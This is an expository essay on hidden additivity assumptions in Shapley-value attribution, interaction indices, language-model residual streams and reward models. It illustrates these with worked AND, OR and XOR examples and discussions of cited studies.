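# Hidden additivity assumptions in attribution, sparse dictionaries and reward models

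## What it means for effects to add up

A function of several parts is additive if it equals a constant plus a separate contribution from each part. A plain shopping bill is additive, since each item adds its price whatever else is in the basket. A two-for-one offer makes the bill non-additive, because the second shirt is free only if the first is in the basket too.

Many methods for explaining and training AI systems add separate parts to get a total. Software that explains a loan decision gives each fact about the applicant a number, and the numbers sum to the model's output. Researchers who study the inside of a language model write its internal state as a sum of simpler pieces. Developers often score an answer on several criteria and add up the scores. Anyone who wants a model to respect the wishes of many people has to combine those wishes, usually by some kind of addition. All of these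 methods rely on additivity, often without the assumption being stated. It can be harmless or badly wrong, and we need a few definitions to tell which.

### Subsets and interactions

A value function v gives a system's output for every subset of its parts that is kept, with the others removed. The parts might be the words in a prompt, the components of a network or the criteria in a grade. For example, v(12) is the output with only parts 1 and 2 kept, v(1) is the output with only part 1, and v(none) is the output with no parts kept. Removing a part usually means replacing it with a baseline, such as zero or an average.

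The notation comes from cooperative game theory, where the parts are players and v is what a group of players can earn together. Additivity means that each part i has a single number c(i), and that the output for any subset is v(none) plus the numbers of the parts in it. Game theorists call such a game "inessential" because the players gain nothing by cooperating. Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge Decomposition and the Shapley Value of a Cooperative Game*, contrast it with a glove game. One player owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and only a pair sells, for 1. Each player alone earns nothing, but the three together earn 1, so no list of separate contributions fits every subset.

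An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. With two parts, the joint effect is v(12) − v(none), and the separate effects are v(1) − v(none) and v(2) − v(none). Subtracting the separate effects from the joint one leaves

interaction = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none).

This is the two-part case of inclusion-exclusion. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, give the formula for groups of any size. It sums the outputs of all the subsets with alternating signs, so that each group gets credit only for what its smaller subgroups leave unexplained. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) favors regrouping the terms as [v(12) − v(2)] − [v(1) − v(none)], which expresses the interaction as the change in part 1's contribution when part 2 is present. The interaction is positive for synergy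 and negative for redundancy.

Three small systems illustrate most of the ways two parts can combine. A safe that needs two keys is an AND. A corridor with two smoke alarms is an OR, because either alarm is enough to wake the house. A staircase light with a switch at each end is an XOR ("exclusive or"), because when the light is off, flipping one switch turns it on and flipping both leaves it off.

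| Parts kept | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 |

We can measure how badly an additive description fits these cases by finding the additive function with the smallest average squared error over the four subsets, then dividing that error by the output's variance. This ratio, the additive residual, is the share of variation that the best additive fit leaves unexplained. A residual of 0.05 means that separate effects explain 95% of the variation. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) applies this measure to the internals of language models.

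For AND the average output is 1/4. Outputs average 1/2 when part 1 is present and 0 when it is absent, so part 1 contributes 1/2 in the best fit, and by symmetry so does part 2. To get the average right, the constant has to be −1/4. The rest is arithmetic:

| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in the best fit | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Contribution of each part | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fitted outputs (none, 1, 2, both) | −1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, 5/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
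| Error at each subset | 1/4 in size | 1/4 in size | 1/2 in size |
| Average squared error | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Variance of the output | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| Additive residual | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

An additive fit captures two thirds of the variance of an AND or an OR and none of the variance of an XOR. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) explain why AND and OR tie in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. Each combines two separate effects with a small XOR term, whose coefficient is −0.25 for AND and +0.25 for OR when XOR takes the values −1 and +1. The residual variance depends on the square of that coefficient, so it is the same for both. Someone who knows only that the residual is one third therefore cannot tell whether both inputs are needed or either one is enough, and that difference matters a good deal for safety work.

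The one-third figure also depends on giving the four subsets equal weight. If each part instead stays in place independently with probability p, the general formula of Ma and colleagues gives a residual for AND of (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is about 5% when p is 0.9 and about 82% when p is 0.1. The gate and its interaction of +1 are the same in both cases. The residual is small at p = 0.9 because the additive fit goes wrong almost only when both parts are missing, which happens one time in a hundred. A small residual can therefore mean that the system has little interaction, or just that the experimenter seldom removed two parts at once.

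### Why people assume additivity

The main reason to assume that effects add up is that an additive function takes far fewer numbers to describe. A system with n parts has 2^n subsets, while an additive function needs only a constant and n contributions. With 16 parts, that is 17 numbers instead of 65,536. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, puts the practical limit for measuring every subset at about 20 inputs, and a one-paragraph prompt already has more words than that.

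A function with fewer unknowns also takes less data to fit. Ma and colleagues worked with 16 parts at a time and measured 384 random subsets, using 256 to fit their functions and 128 to check them. Those 256 measurements are plenty for the 17 coefficients of an additive function. They are also enough, by a smaller margin, for a function with a term for each of the 120 pairs, but they can't determine all the higher-order terms without further assumptions.

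When effects add up, each number can also be read alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the toy model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₁x₃ − 15. Raising x₂ by one always lowers the output by 3. Raising x₁ by one changes the output by 2 + x₃, so a reader has to know x₃ to know the effect. With dozens of such products, nobody can keep track of all the values they would need.

When a system is not additive, additive scores alone don't show how each input acts. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compared each input's effect by itself with its effect in combination with the others on eight real datasets. Among pairs of inputs with nearly identical additive scores, between 45% and 57% acted in different ways. For example, one input might act by itself and the other only in combination. In a model of medical insurance costs, a single score for smoking hides that smoking had a large effect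 of its own plus an interaction whose sign changed at a body-mass index of 30.

### The choice of scale

Suppose a developer puts two safeguards between a model and its users, and each fails independently one time in ten. The probability v that a harmful answer gets through is then 1 with no safeguard, 0.1 with either one, and 0.01 with both. The interaction is large, at 0.01 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.81. Each safeguard alone lowers v by 0.9, so adding their separate effects would predict an impossible probability of 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8.

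In base-ten logarithms, the four outputs become 0, −1, −1 and −2, and the interaction is −2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 0. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the same two safeguards are exactly additive in log probability but far from additive in probability. Medical statisticians routinely deal with this dependence on scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction of two treatments both as a difference of response rates, as above, and as a ratio that equals 1 when the treatments' effects multiply.

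The two scales suit different questions, and neither is the true one. On the logarithmic scale, zero interaction means that the safeguards fail independently. If they tend to miss the same answers and fail together one time in twenty, the interaction rises to about +0.7, which directly indicates shared weaknesses. On the probability scale, the interaction is 0.81 even when the safeguards fail independently, so shared weaknesses would only add to a number that was already above zero.

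The choice of scale has misled people in practice. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions between sex and inherited variation in about 300,000 people. They found one for height with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁹, which would normally be conclusive, but it disappeared when they analysed the logarithm of height (p = 0.09). Men are taller on average, so a gene variant that adds 1% to height adds more centimetres in men. Across 32 traits, 23% of the significant interactions with sex disappeared after taking logarithms, and 46% disappeared under some power transformation. Most of the interactions for testosterone remained, as expected from the biology.

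A change of scale can remove some interactions but not others. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the rule from measurement theory: if the lines on an interaction graph do not cross, some order-preserving rescaling makes them parallel. When part 1 raises the output whether or not part 2 is present, the interaction may be due only to the choice of units. No order-preserving rescaling can remove the interaction in XOR, because part 1 raises the output when part 2 is absent and lowers it when part 2 is present. The exact AND table is a borderline case, because part 1 has no effect when part 2 is absent and rescaling cannot create one. But if the outputs are 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 1 instead of 0, 0, 0 and 1, taking logarithms makes the table perfectly additive.

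### The choice of baseline

What replaces a removed part matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey take the model x₁ × x₂ with both inputs at 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), this gives the AND table, and a fair division gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the model and its prediction are the same, but replacing the first input with its baseline value changes nothing, since both are 1. The outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the interaction is zero, and the second input gets all the credit.

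The choice of baseline can even change the sign of an interaction. For an AND evaluated at the input (1, 0) against the baseline (0, 1), the interaction is −1, the same as for an OR with both inputs on. Oh uses this sort of coincidence to argue that an interaction value alone is not enough to identify the logic behind it.

Inside a neural network, there is rarely an obvious value to use in place of a component's output. Researchers often use zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is arbitrary with respect to how the network operates. Alternatives include the component's average output, its output on a different input, and the constant that reduces the model's performance least. Some replacements also create combinations of values that never occur in the data. If two inputs are always equal in training, for example, changing one can produce (1, 0), and the model's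 output on that combination may be uninformative.

Biologists have debated a similar problem. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argued that most studies of mutations overestimate interactions because they measure every effect from one reference protein, which spreads noise and local quirks through the whole analysis. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied that the reference-free method is mathematically equivalent to the least-squares fits used in many of the original studies, and that only the interpretation of the parameters differs. If the reply is right, the amount of "interaction" in a protein can change while every prediction stays the same. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has two separate effects and an interaction. It equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, so if both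 variables are measured from −1 instead of 0, only an interaction and a constant remain.

### Three claims that sound alike

Saying that effects add up can mean that the system is additive, that a summary of the system is additive, or that the quantity people care about is additive. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The system is additive if every interaction in v is zero for a given scale and baseline. Experimenters can test this by removing parts together as well as one at a time.

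An additive summary is much easier to find, since every system has one. Shapley values, for example, divide a joint effect among the parts, and they sum to the total in the glove game as well as in an inessential game. Even a summary that fits well doesn't show that the parts act additively. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that additive effects typically account for over half of the genetic variation in a trait, and often for nearly all of it. They also showed that this is expected even when genes interact, because of how common or rare gene variants are, much as the AND gate above looks additive at p = 0.9.

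An additive model that is fitted first accounts for as much of the variation as it can, whatever the mechanism. In *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, Huang and Mackay (2016) instead started with a non-additive model, in which one copy of a gene variant has the same effect as two. It also captured most of the variation, even in simulated traits that were purely additive. On real data for human height, the non-additive models explained slightly more than the additive one. A good additive fit can be enough for a breeder who wants predictions, but it is less informative about what happens when two genes, or two components of a network, change at once.

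Whether what people care about is additive is a question of ethics as much as measurement. G. E. Moore warned in 1903 that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and Shelly Kagan later called moral arguments that assume additivity the "additive fallacy". Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses an example inspired by Kant in which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Because the effect of happiness changes sign, as in an XOR, no rescaling will make virtue and happiness additive.

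Brown himself is more sceptical. He argues that additivity can always accommodate Kant if one picks the parts carefully and counts no overlap twice. The values sum if the second part is "happy if virtuous" instead of "happy". Additivity in that case is close to a bookkeeping convention. It is a substantive claim only where at least some parts can exist by themselves, as a bicycle pedal can but the colour red, without a particular shade, cannot. This seems a useful test outside ethics as well. When someone can run a system with one part alone and record the output, v(1) is a measurement, so nobody is free to adjust it afterwards to make the values sum.

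### The sums inside a language model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers for every position in the text and outputs an altered vector. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation.

An attention head is a unit within a layer that moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each layer has many heads working in parallel and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) that processes each position separately.

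The residual stream is the running sum that connects the layers. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes it as a single state that starts from the vector for the input word and grows by the output of each attention and MLP block. Each block receives only the current total, so it cannot selectively retrieve what an earlier layer contributed. A newer design, attention residuals, keeps the earlier outputs separate and lets the network reweight them at each step, but the fixed sum is still standard. The fixed sum makes the stream additive by construction, but the model's final output need not be additive. Later blocks apply non-linear functions to the total, so two contributions that simply add in the stream can reinforce or cancel each other further on.

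A reward model scores responses, and developers use its scores to train another model. To build one, they show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the reward model to agree with the choices (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

Training from human feedback then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started as. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a statistical problem of inferring one hidden reward from noisy judgments that may differ from person to person. So a single number must represent many people's opinions about many qualities of an answer before the language model learns from it.

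## Shapley values: sharing a joint effect among inputs

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing money that several players earn together. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each is paid the amount by which they increase the total. That amount depends on who has already joined, so the rule averages it over every possible order of joining. This average is the player's Shapley value.

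In the glove game, the owner of the left glove adds nothing by arriving first and adds 1 by arriving second or third. That owner arrives second or third in four of the six orders, so their Shapley value is 4/6, or 2/3. The two owners of right gloves split the rest equally, getting 1/6 each, as Stern and Tettenhorst work out.

For n players, the value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

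where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, since there are |S|! ways to arrange the players before i and (n − 1 − |S|)! ways to arrange the players after. With two players both weights are 1/2, so player 1 gets half of v(1) − v(none) plus half of v(12) − v(2).

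### What the additivity axiom adds

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four axioms when v(none) is 0. The payments must sum to what everyone earns together (efficiency). A player who never changes the total gets nothing (the null-player axiom). Two players who make the same difference to every subset get the same payment (symmetry). If the same players play two games and pool the proceeds, each player gets the sum of their payments from the two games (linearity, or additivity).

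The last axiom concerns sums of games. It doesn't say that players act independently within a game, though its name may suggest this, and it applies even to games that consist only of interaction. In the AND gate from the previous section, the two players are interchangeable and earn 1 together, so symmetry and efficiency give them 1/2 each. The OR gate is the sum of a game in which player 1 earns 1 alone and a game in which player 2 earns 1 alone, minus an AND to correct for counting the pair twice. By linearity, player 1 gets 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2, and so does player 2. For the XOR gate we subtract the AND twice, which leaves 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for each player.

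The proof that the four axioms allow only one rule works the same way. Sarpong and Commey explain that every game is a weighted sum of "unanimity games", each worth 1 if every member of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. The first three axioms require that 1 to be split equally among the group's members, and linearity then determines the shares in every other game.

### From payments to explanations

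An additive form does enter when people use Shapley values to explain a model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (short for "Shapley additive explanations"), which treats the inputs to a model as the players and the prediction as the earnings. They define an explanation as a small model in its own right:

g(z) = φ(0) + φ(1)z₁ + ... + φ(n)zₙ,

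where each z is 1 if the corresponding input is present and 0 if it is missing. This is an additive function. Lundberg and Lee found that six existing explanation methods already had this form, and they asked which numbers to put in it.

The Shapley values are the only numbers that satisfy three requirements. With every input present, g must equal the model's actual prediction. An input that is missing from the original example must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every subset, that input's number must not fall.

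The first property ties g to the model when all inputs are present, and the constant is the output when none are. That covers two subsets out of 2^n. For all the others, g can be as wrong as the interactions make it:

| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the two inputs | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output after removing one input, according to g | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
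| Actual output after removing one input | 0 | 1 | 1 |

SHAP gives AND and OR the same explanation. The least-squares fits in the previous section differed only in their constants, which were −1/4 for AND and 1/4 for OR. SHAP fixes the constant at v(none), which is 0 for both gates.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that SHAP is a weighted least-squares fit. The subsets with no inputs and with all inputs get infinite weight, so the fit must be exact there. Any other subset, with k of the n inputs, gets weight (n − 1) / [C(n,k) k (n − k)], where C(n,k) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten inputs, a subset that keeps one input has 70 times the weight of a subset that keeps five. Their method KernelSHAP estimates the values by weighted regression on a sample of subsets.

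### Deciding what to remove

Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous instructions after reading two documents, and let v be 1 when it gives them and 0 otherwise. Each document gets a Shapley value of 1/2 whether the chatbot needed both documents or either one was enough. Deleting one document solves the problem in the first case but changes nothing in the second, where a developer who trusted the scores would expect to have halved the danger.

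The scores become even less helpful with more documents. If ten documents are each sufficient to produce the harmful answer, each gets a score of 0.1, and the same is true if the model needs all ten. That score makes each document look unimportant in both cases. Yet the developer can delete any nine documents in the first case and still get the harmful answer, while deleting any one in the second case prevents it.

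XOR is worse because the explanation can give an input a score of zero even though removing it turns the output on. Something similar could happen if one document contains a harmful request and another contains a warning that cancels it. This isn't exactly an XOR, because the warning does nothing alone, but deleting the warning carries the same danger.

The developer can often run the model to check. Deleting each of ten documents in turn takes ten runs, and trying each document alone takes ten more. These twenty runs distinguish the ten-way AND from the ten-way OR, but they won't find every mixture, such as two documents that can substitute for each other within a larger group. Testing all pairs of deletions would take another 45 runs.

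Abductive explanations, which *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) contrasts with Shapley values, fit this task better. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction when held fixed, whatever the other inputs are. For an AND with both inputs on, the only such set contains both inputs. For an OR with both inputs on, there are two sets, each containing one input. To change the prediction, the developer has to change at least one input in every such set, so changing one input is enough for the AND, while the OR requires changing both. Finding one of these sets requires checking a number of subsets that grows linearly with the number of inputs, while computing exact Shapley values requires all subsets. But each check has to establish that no setting of the free inputs changes the prediction, which may be hard for a large model.

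### One game per player

Shapley values also come from a geometric construction, which shows the information they discard. Each subset of players is a corner of a cube, and an edge joins two corners when their subsets differ by one player. With two players, the cube is a square. Each edge represents one player joining a subset, and the resulting change in v is that player's marginal contribution.

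Stern and Tettenhorst first keep only player 1's contributions and set the changes along all other edges to zero. In an AND, player 1 contributes 0 when joining first and 1 when joining second, so the changes sum to 0 along the route none → 1 → both and to 1 along none → 2 → both. No game can have these changes, because a game has only one value at each corner. They therefore take the game whose changes are closest in the least-squares sense, and call it player 1's component game. This applies the Hodge decomposition, which splits a set of changes along edges into a part that some function on the corners could produce and a part that none could.

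The component games of all the players sum to the original game on every subset, and a component game's value with everyone present is that player's Shapley value. Lim (2021), in *A Hodge Theoretic Extension of Shapley Axioms*, gives the numbers for a two-player AND. Those for OR and XOR follow by linearity:

| Player 1's component game | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 present | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
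| Only player 2 present | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

AND and OR differ in the first two rows and agree in the last, which is the only one that a Shapley explanation reports.

Lim explains why player 1 gets −1/4 while absent by having players join and leave at random until they first form the group in question. Suppose that group is player 2 alone. In one case in four, the last step is player 1 leaving a complete pair. Player 1 then loses 1 by leaving, and player 2 has gained 1 by arriving earlier. Otherwise, each player's gains and losses cancel or never occur. The average is −1/4 for player 1 and +1/4 for player 2, and Lim argues that these are fair shares too.

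### Shapley residuals

The component game is only the closest fit, so it leaves an error on the edges. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals* (2021), propose measuring this error, which is otherwise discarded. Player i's residual lists, for each edge, the difference between i's actual contribution and the change in i's component game. All the residuals are zero exactly when the game is additive.

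For an AND, each of the four differences has size 1/4, so the residual has length 1/2. An OR has the same differences with the signs reversed, so the length is again 1/2, and for an XOR it is 1. The length, like the additive residual, therefore doesn't distinguish AND from OR, but the signs of the differences do, as does v itself.

The residuals are still a useful warning, because very different models can have the same Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), using independent inputs with mean zero. Every input has a Shapley value of 1 in both models. But in the second model, increasing x₂ raises the output twice as fast as increasing x₁, and only that model has nonzero residuals, for x₂ and x₃. The residual of the pair {x₂, x₃} is zero, which shows that the two inputs interact only with each other.

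Their invented admissions model has more serious consequences. It uses the applicant's gender g and department d, each coded as −1 or 1, and admits people when g + d − 2gd is positive. A woman (g = 1) who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man with the same application scores 2 and is admitted. Yet both of her Shapley values are zero, because the game is exactly an XOR. Learning her gender alone raises the expected score by 1, and learning it after her department lowers it by 1. An auditor who read a zero as "gender played no part" would clear a model that discriminates.

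The same cancellation occurred in a model trained on real data. Kumar and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour, and it separated occupied from empty rooms almost perfectly on test data. The tree gave an average probability of 0.24. It gave 0.40 when only the light level of 320 was known, 0.25 when only the hour, 10, was known, and 0.01 when both were known. Light raised the prediction by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known. The Shapley value for light is the average of these two effects, −0.04, which looks negligible.

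Exact residuals are practical only for small numbers of inputs because they require the output for every subset. Kumar and colleagues also say that nobody has yet tested whether seeing residuals helps people make better decisions, and that users could misread residuals just as they misread Shapley values.

### The impossibility theorems

Shapley explanations can mislead for reasons other than interactions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods can do no better than guessing when answering some ordinary questions about a model.

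The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear, in the theorems' sense, if each input's score in an additive model f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... is the same as it would be for that input's term alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients scores an input by following a straight line from the baseline to the example and adding up the model's sensitivity to that input along the way.

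The result also requires that the input can vary around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. The class of possible models must include functions made of a few straight pieces, as the class of ordinary neural networks does. The result does not hold for linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly.

A user then sees the scores and has to choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls with this input". Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of choosing the second when it is true, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of choosing the first when it is true. If the user tosses a coin instead, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the scores can get a higher sum.

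A simple example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a loan model has one input, income, and gives a score of 0.6 at an income of 50 and 0.2 at the baseline income of 0. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.4. In one version of the model, the score rises from 0.2 at income 0 to 0.5 at 45 and 0.7 at 55. In another, it rises from 0.2 to 0.7 at 45, then falls to 0.5 at 55. Both versions give 0.6 at 50 and so get the same attribution, but a raise helps the applicant in the first and hurts in the second. In general, one can choose any behaviour near the example and still get any attribution by changing the model further away.

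Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to three tasks. The first is describing local behaviour, meaning whether the output changes when an input changes slightly. The second is recourse, where someone who received a bad decision wants to know whether to raise or lower an input. The third is finding spurious inputs, such as a watermark on an X-ray, that shouldn't affect the output. One can't infer from a positive score that raising the input raises the output, or from a score of zero that the model ignores the input.

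They also criticise a study that treated clinical-trial eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patient survival. The theorem seems to apply less directly here than they suggest, because it requires inputs that can take more than a few values, whereas a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. An XOR supports the objection without the theorem, since both of its inputs have Shapley values of zero but dropping either one changes the outcome.

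A guarantee that covers every possible network is demanding, and trained networks may be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested the scores on trained networks. They used five tables of data, including credit approvals and wine origins, and three sets of images, and trained ten networks for each. They then moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the change in output with what the scores implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the gradient (the slope of the output at the example itself), did much better on some tables, but on images every method performed at about chance level.

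Sarpong and Commey summarise the result too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem does not cover the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer the local question perfectly for a small enough neighbourhood.

They advise defining the task first and then querying the model directly. To check for a spurious input, the user varies that input at random and sees whether the output moves. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%. Their formula then gives 92% sensitivity after five queries, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they estimate that testing ten watermark pixels together, for the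 kind of joint effect that additive scores leave out, would take roughly 20,000.

### Interactions or the baseline?

The proof of the impossibility theorems uses models without interactions between inputs, so it doesn't show that interactions make additive explanations fail. Bilodeau and colleagues construct these models as sums of one-input functions, and the loan example has only one input. They also examine a family of one-input models, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, and show that the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time under a mild condition on the baseline.

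The problem is that the score compares the example with a distant baseline, while the user wants to know about small changes nearby. Completeness requires that comparison because it makes the scores sum to the full difference between the model's outputs at the two points. Shapley residuals would not reveal the problem here, because Kumar and colleagues prove that they are zero for additive models when the values of missing inputs are drawn independently of the inputs kept.

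Shapley values fail on the AND and OR gates for the opposite reason. The question and the score use the same comparison with the baseline, so the whole error comes from interactions. If the model is additive, an input's Shapley value exactly equals the drop in output when that input is set to its baseline. This is a strength of SHAP, and it applies to many simple models.

Sometimes the value function creates an interaction that the model doesn't have. Lundberg and Lee originally defined a missing input by averaging the model's output over the input's likely values given the remaining inputs. Kumar and colleagues apply this definition to x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), with correlation α between the inputs. The Shapley values are 1 + α and 3 − α. With nearly perfect correlation, both are about 2, although x₂ has three times the weight of x₁. The game is not additive even though the model is, because knowing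 one input reveals much about the other. KernelSHAP instead fills in missing inputs independently of the ones kept, which restores the values 1 and 3 but can produce unrealistic inputs.

### A fair division put to other uses

The best defence of the Shapley value is that it was meant to divide a total, not to predict what happens when someone intervenes. In the glove game, the total stays at 1 if one of the two right-glove owners leaves, but this doesn't show that a payment of 1/6 to that owner was wrong. It is also reasonable to split the total equally between the two players in an AND, and between the two in an OR, because neither player in either pair has a better claim than the other. For someone who wants to divide the gap between an applicant's score and the average score among the inputs, the axioms are good reasons to use the Shapley value.

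But the axioms justify Shapley values only for sharing a joint effect among inputs. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) find problems with both the mathematical case for these methods and their suitability for what people want from explanations. Lundberg and Lee recommended explanations partly because they give insight into how to improve a model, which involves changing the model. Even choosing which inputs to keep is a separate problem. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley axioms don't lead to a suitable selection.

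So the Shapley value doesn't seem to be refuted, but its axioms alone don't seem to justify using it as a guide to deletion. Whether it guides deletion well in a particular system has to be tested, because that depends on how strongly the inputs interact there.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's survey gives the most recent advice on presenting such scores. It argues that every additive attribution depends on choices the reader usually can't see, and proposes a ten-item checklist for disclosing them. For a Shapley explanation, the most important choice is often the value function, which determines how missing inputs are filled in. A missing input can take a fixed reference value, a value drawn from a reference distribution, or a value consistent with the remaining inputs. The last two agree only if the inputs are independent. Other methods depend on the path from the baseline to the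 example, on how they perturb the example, or on the rule for passing scores back through a network.

These choices help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. They argue that we can learn about the model from such a disagreement only if the same choices were made for both methods. They also defend dependence on the baseline as correct, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. The dependence becomes a fault when researchers present the resulting scores as the only possible ones or don't say which baseline they used.

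This kind of disclosure would prevent many misreadings, including some of those behind the impossibility theorems. A reader who knows that the baseline is an income of zero is less likely to take the score as advice about a small raise. But disclosure would not help with AND and OR. Two researchers could state the same value function and baseline and publish the same scores of 1/2 and 1/2, even though deleting one input changes the output of AND but not of OR. Scores used to decide whether to delete an input should therefore be reported with the measured output after removing each input, and after removing the most likely substitutes together.

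## Finding interactions among prompt words and training examples

The AND and OR gates get the same Shapley values because SHAP scores each input but not the pair. Scoring the pair as well would distinguish the gates, and game theorists worked out how to do that in the 1990s. Doing this for prompts and training sets is harder because there are so many possible groups. A prompt can have a thousand words and a training set can have millions of examples, so a practical method has to find the groups that matter while skipping nearly all the others.

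### Scores for groups

Two inputs may interact differently depending on what else is present. In 1999 Grabisch and Roubens proposed measuring the interaction of inputs i and j in every context T, where T is a set of other inputs that stay in place throughout:

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

Their index averages this over all contexts of the same size, then averages the results over the sizes. For larger groups, the longer inclusion-exclusion sum replaces these four terms. For a single input, the average is the Shapley value.

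The index is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. But *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that it gives up efficiency, because the Shapley values of the single inputs already sum to the output before the pair scores are added. For an AND of two inputs, the scores sum to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, while the output is 1.

There are two ways to restore the sum. The n-Shapley values, which Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) introduced in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, score groups of up to n inputs and take credit back from the smaller groups. With n = 2, an input's new score is its Shapley value minus half of every pair score that involves it. Faith-Shap instead repeats SHAP's least-squares fit with the same weights, but adds terms for pairs, or for groups up to any chosen size. With two inputs, both methods give the same scores:

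| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Grabisch-Roubens score of the pair | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Sum of these three scores | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Single inputs, n-Shapley (n = 2) and Faith-Shap | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Pair, n-Shapley (n = 2) and Faith-Shap | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Sum of these three scores | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Actual output with both inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

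n-Shapley and Faith-Shap can differ when the model has interactions among more inputs than the explanation allows. For an AND of four inputs, explained with interactions of at most two inputs, n-Shapley gives each pair 1/3 and Faith-Shap gives each pair 3/10.

All three indices satisfy the linearity, symmetry and null-player axioms. The Grabisch-Roubens index also keeps the original Shapley values for single inputs. The n-Shapley values add up to the total and keep the Grabisch-Roubens scores for the largest groups. Faith-Shap scores also add up to the total, and they fit the remaining subsets as closely as the method's weights allow.

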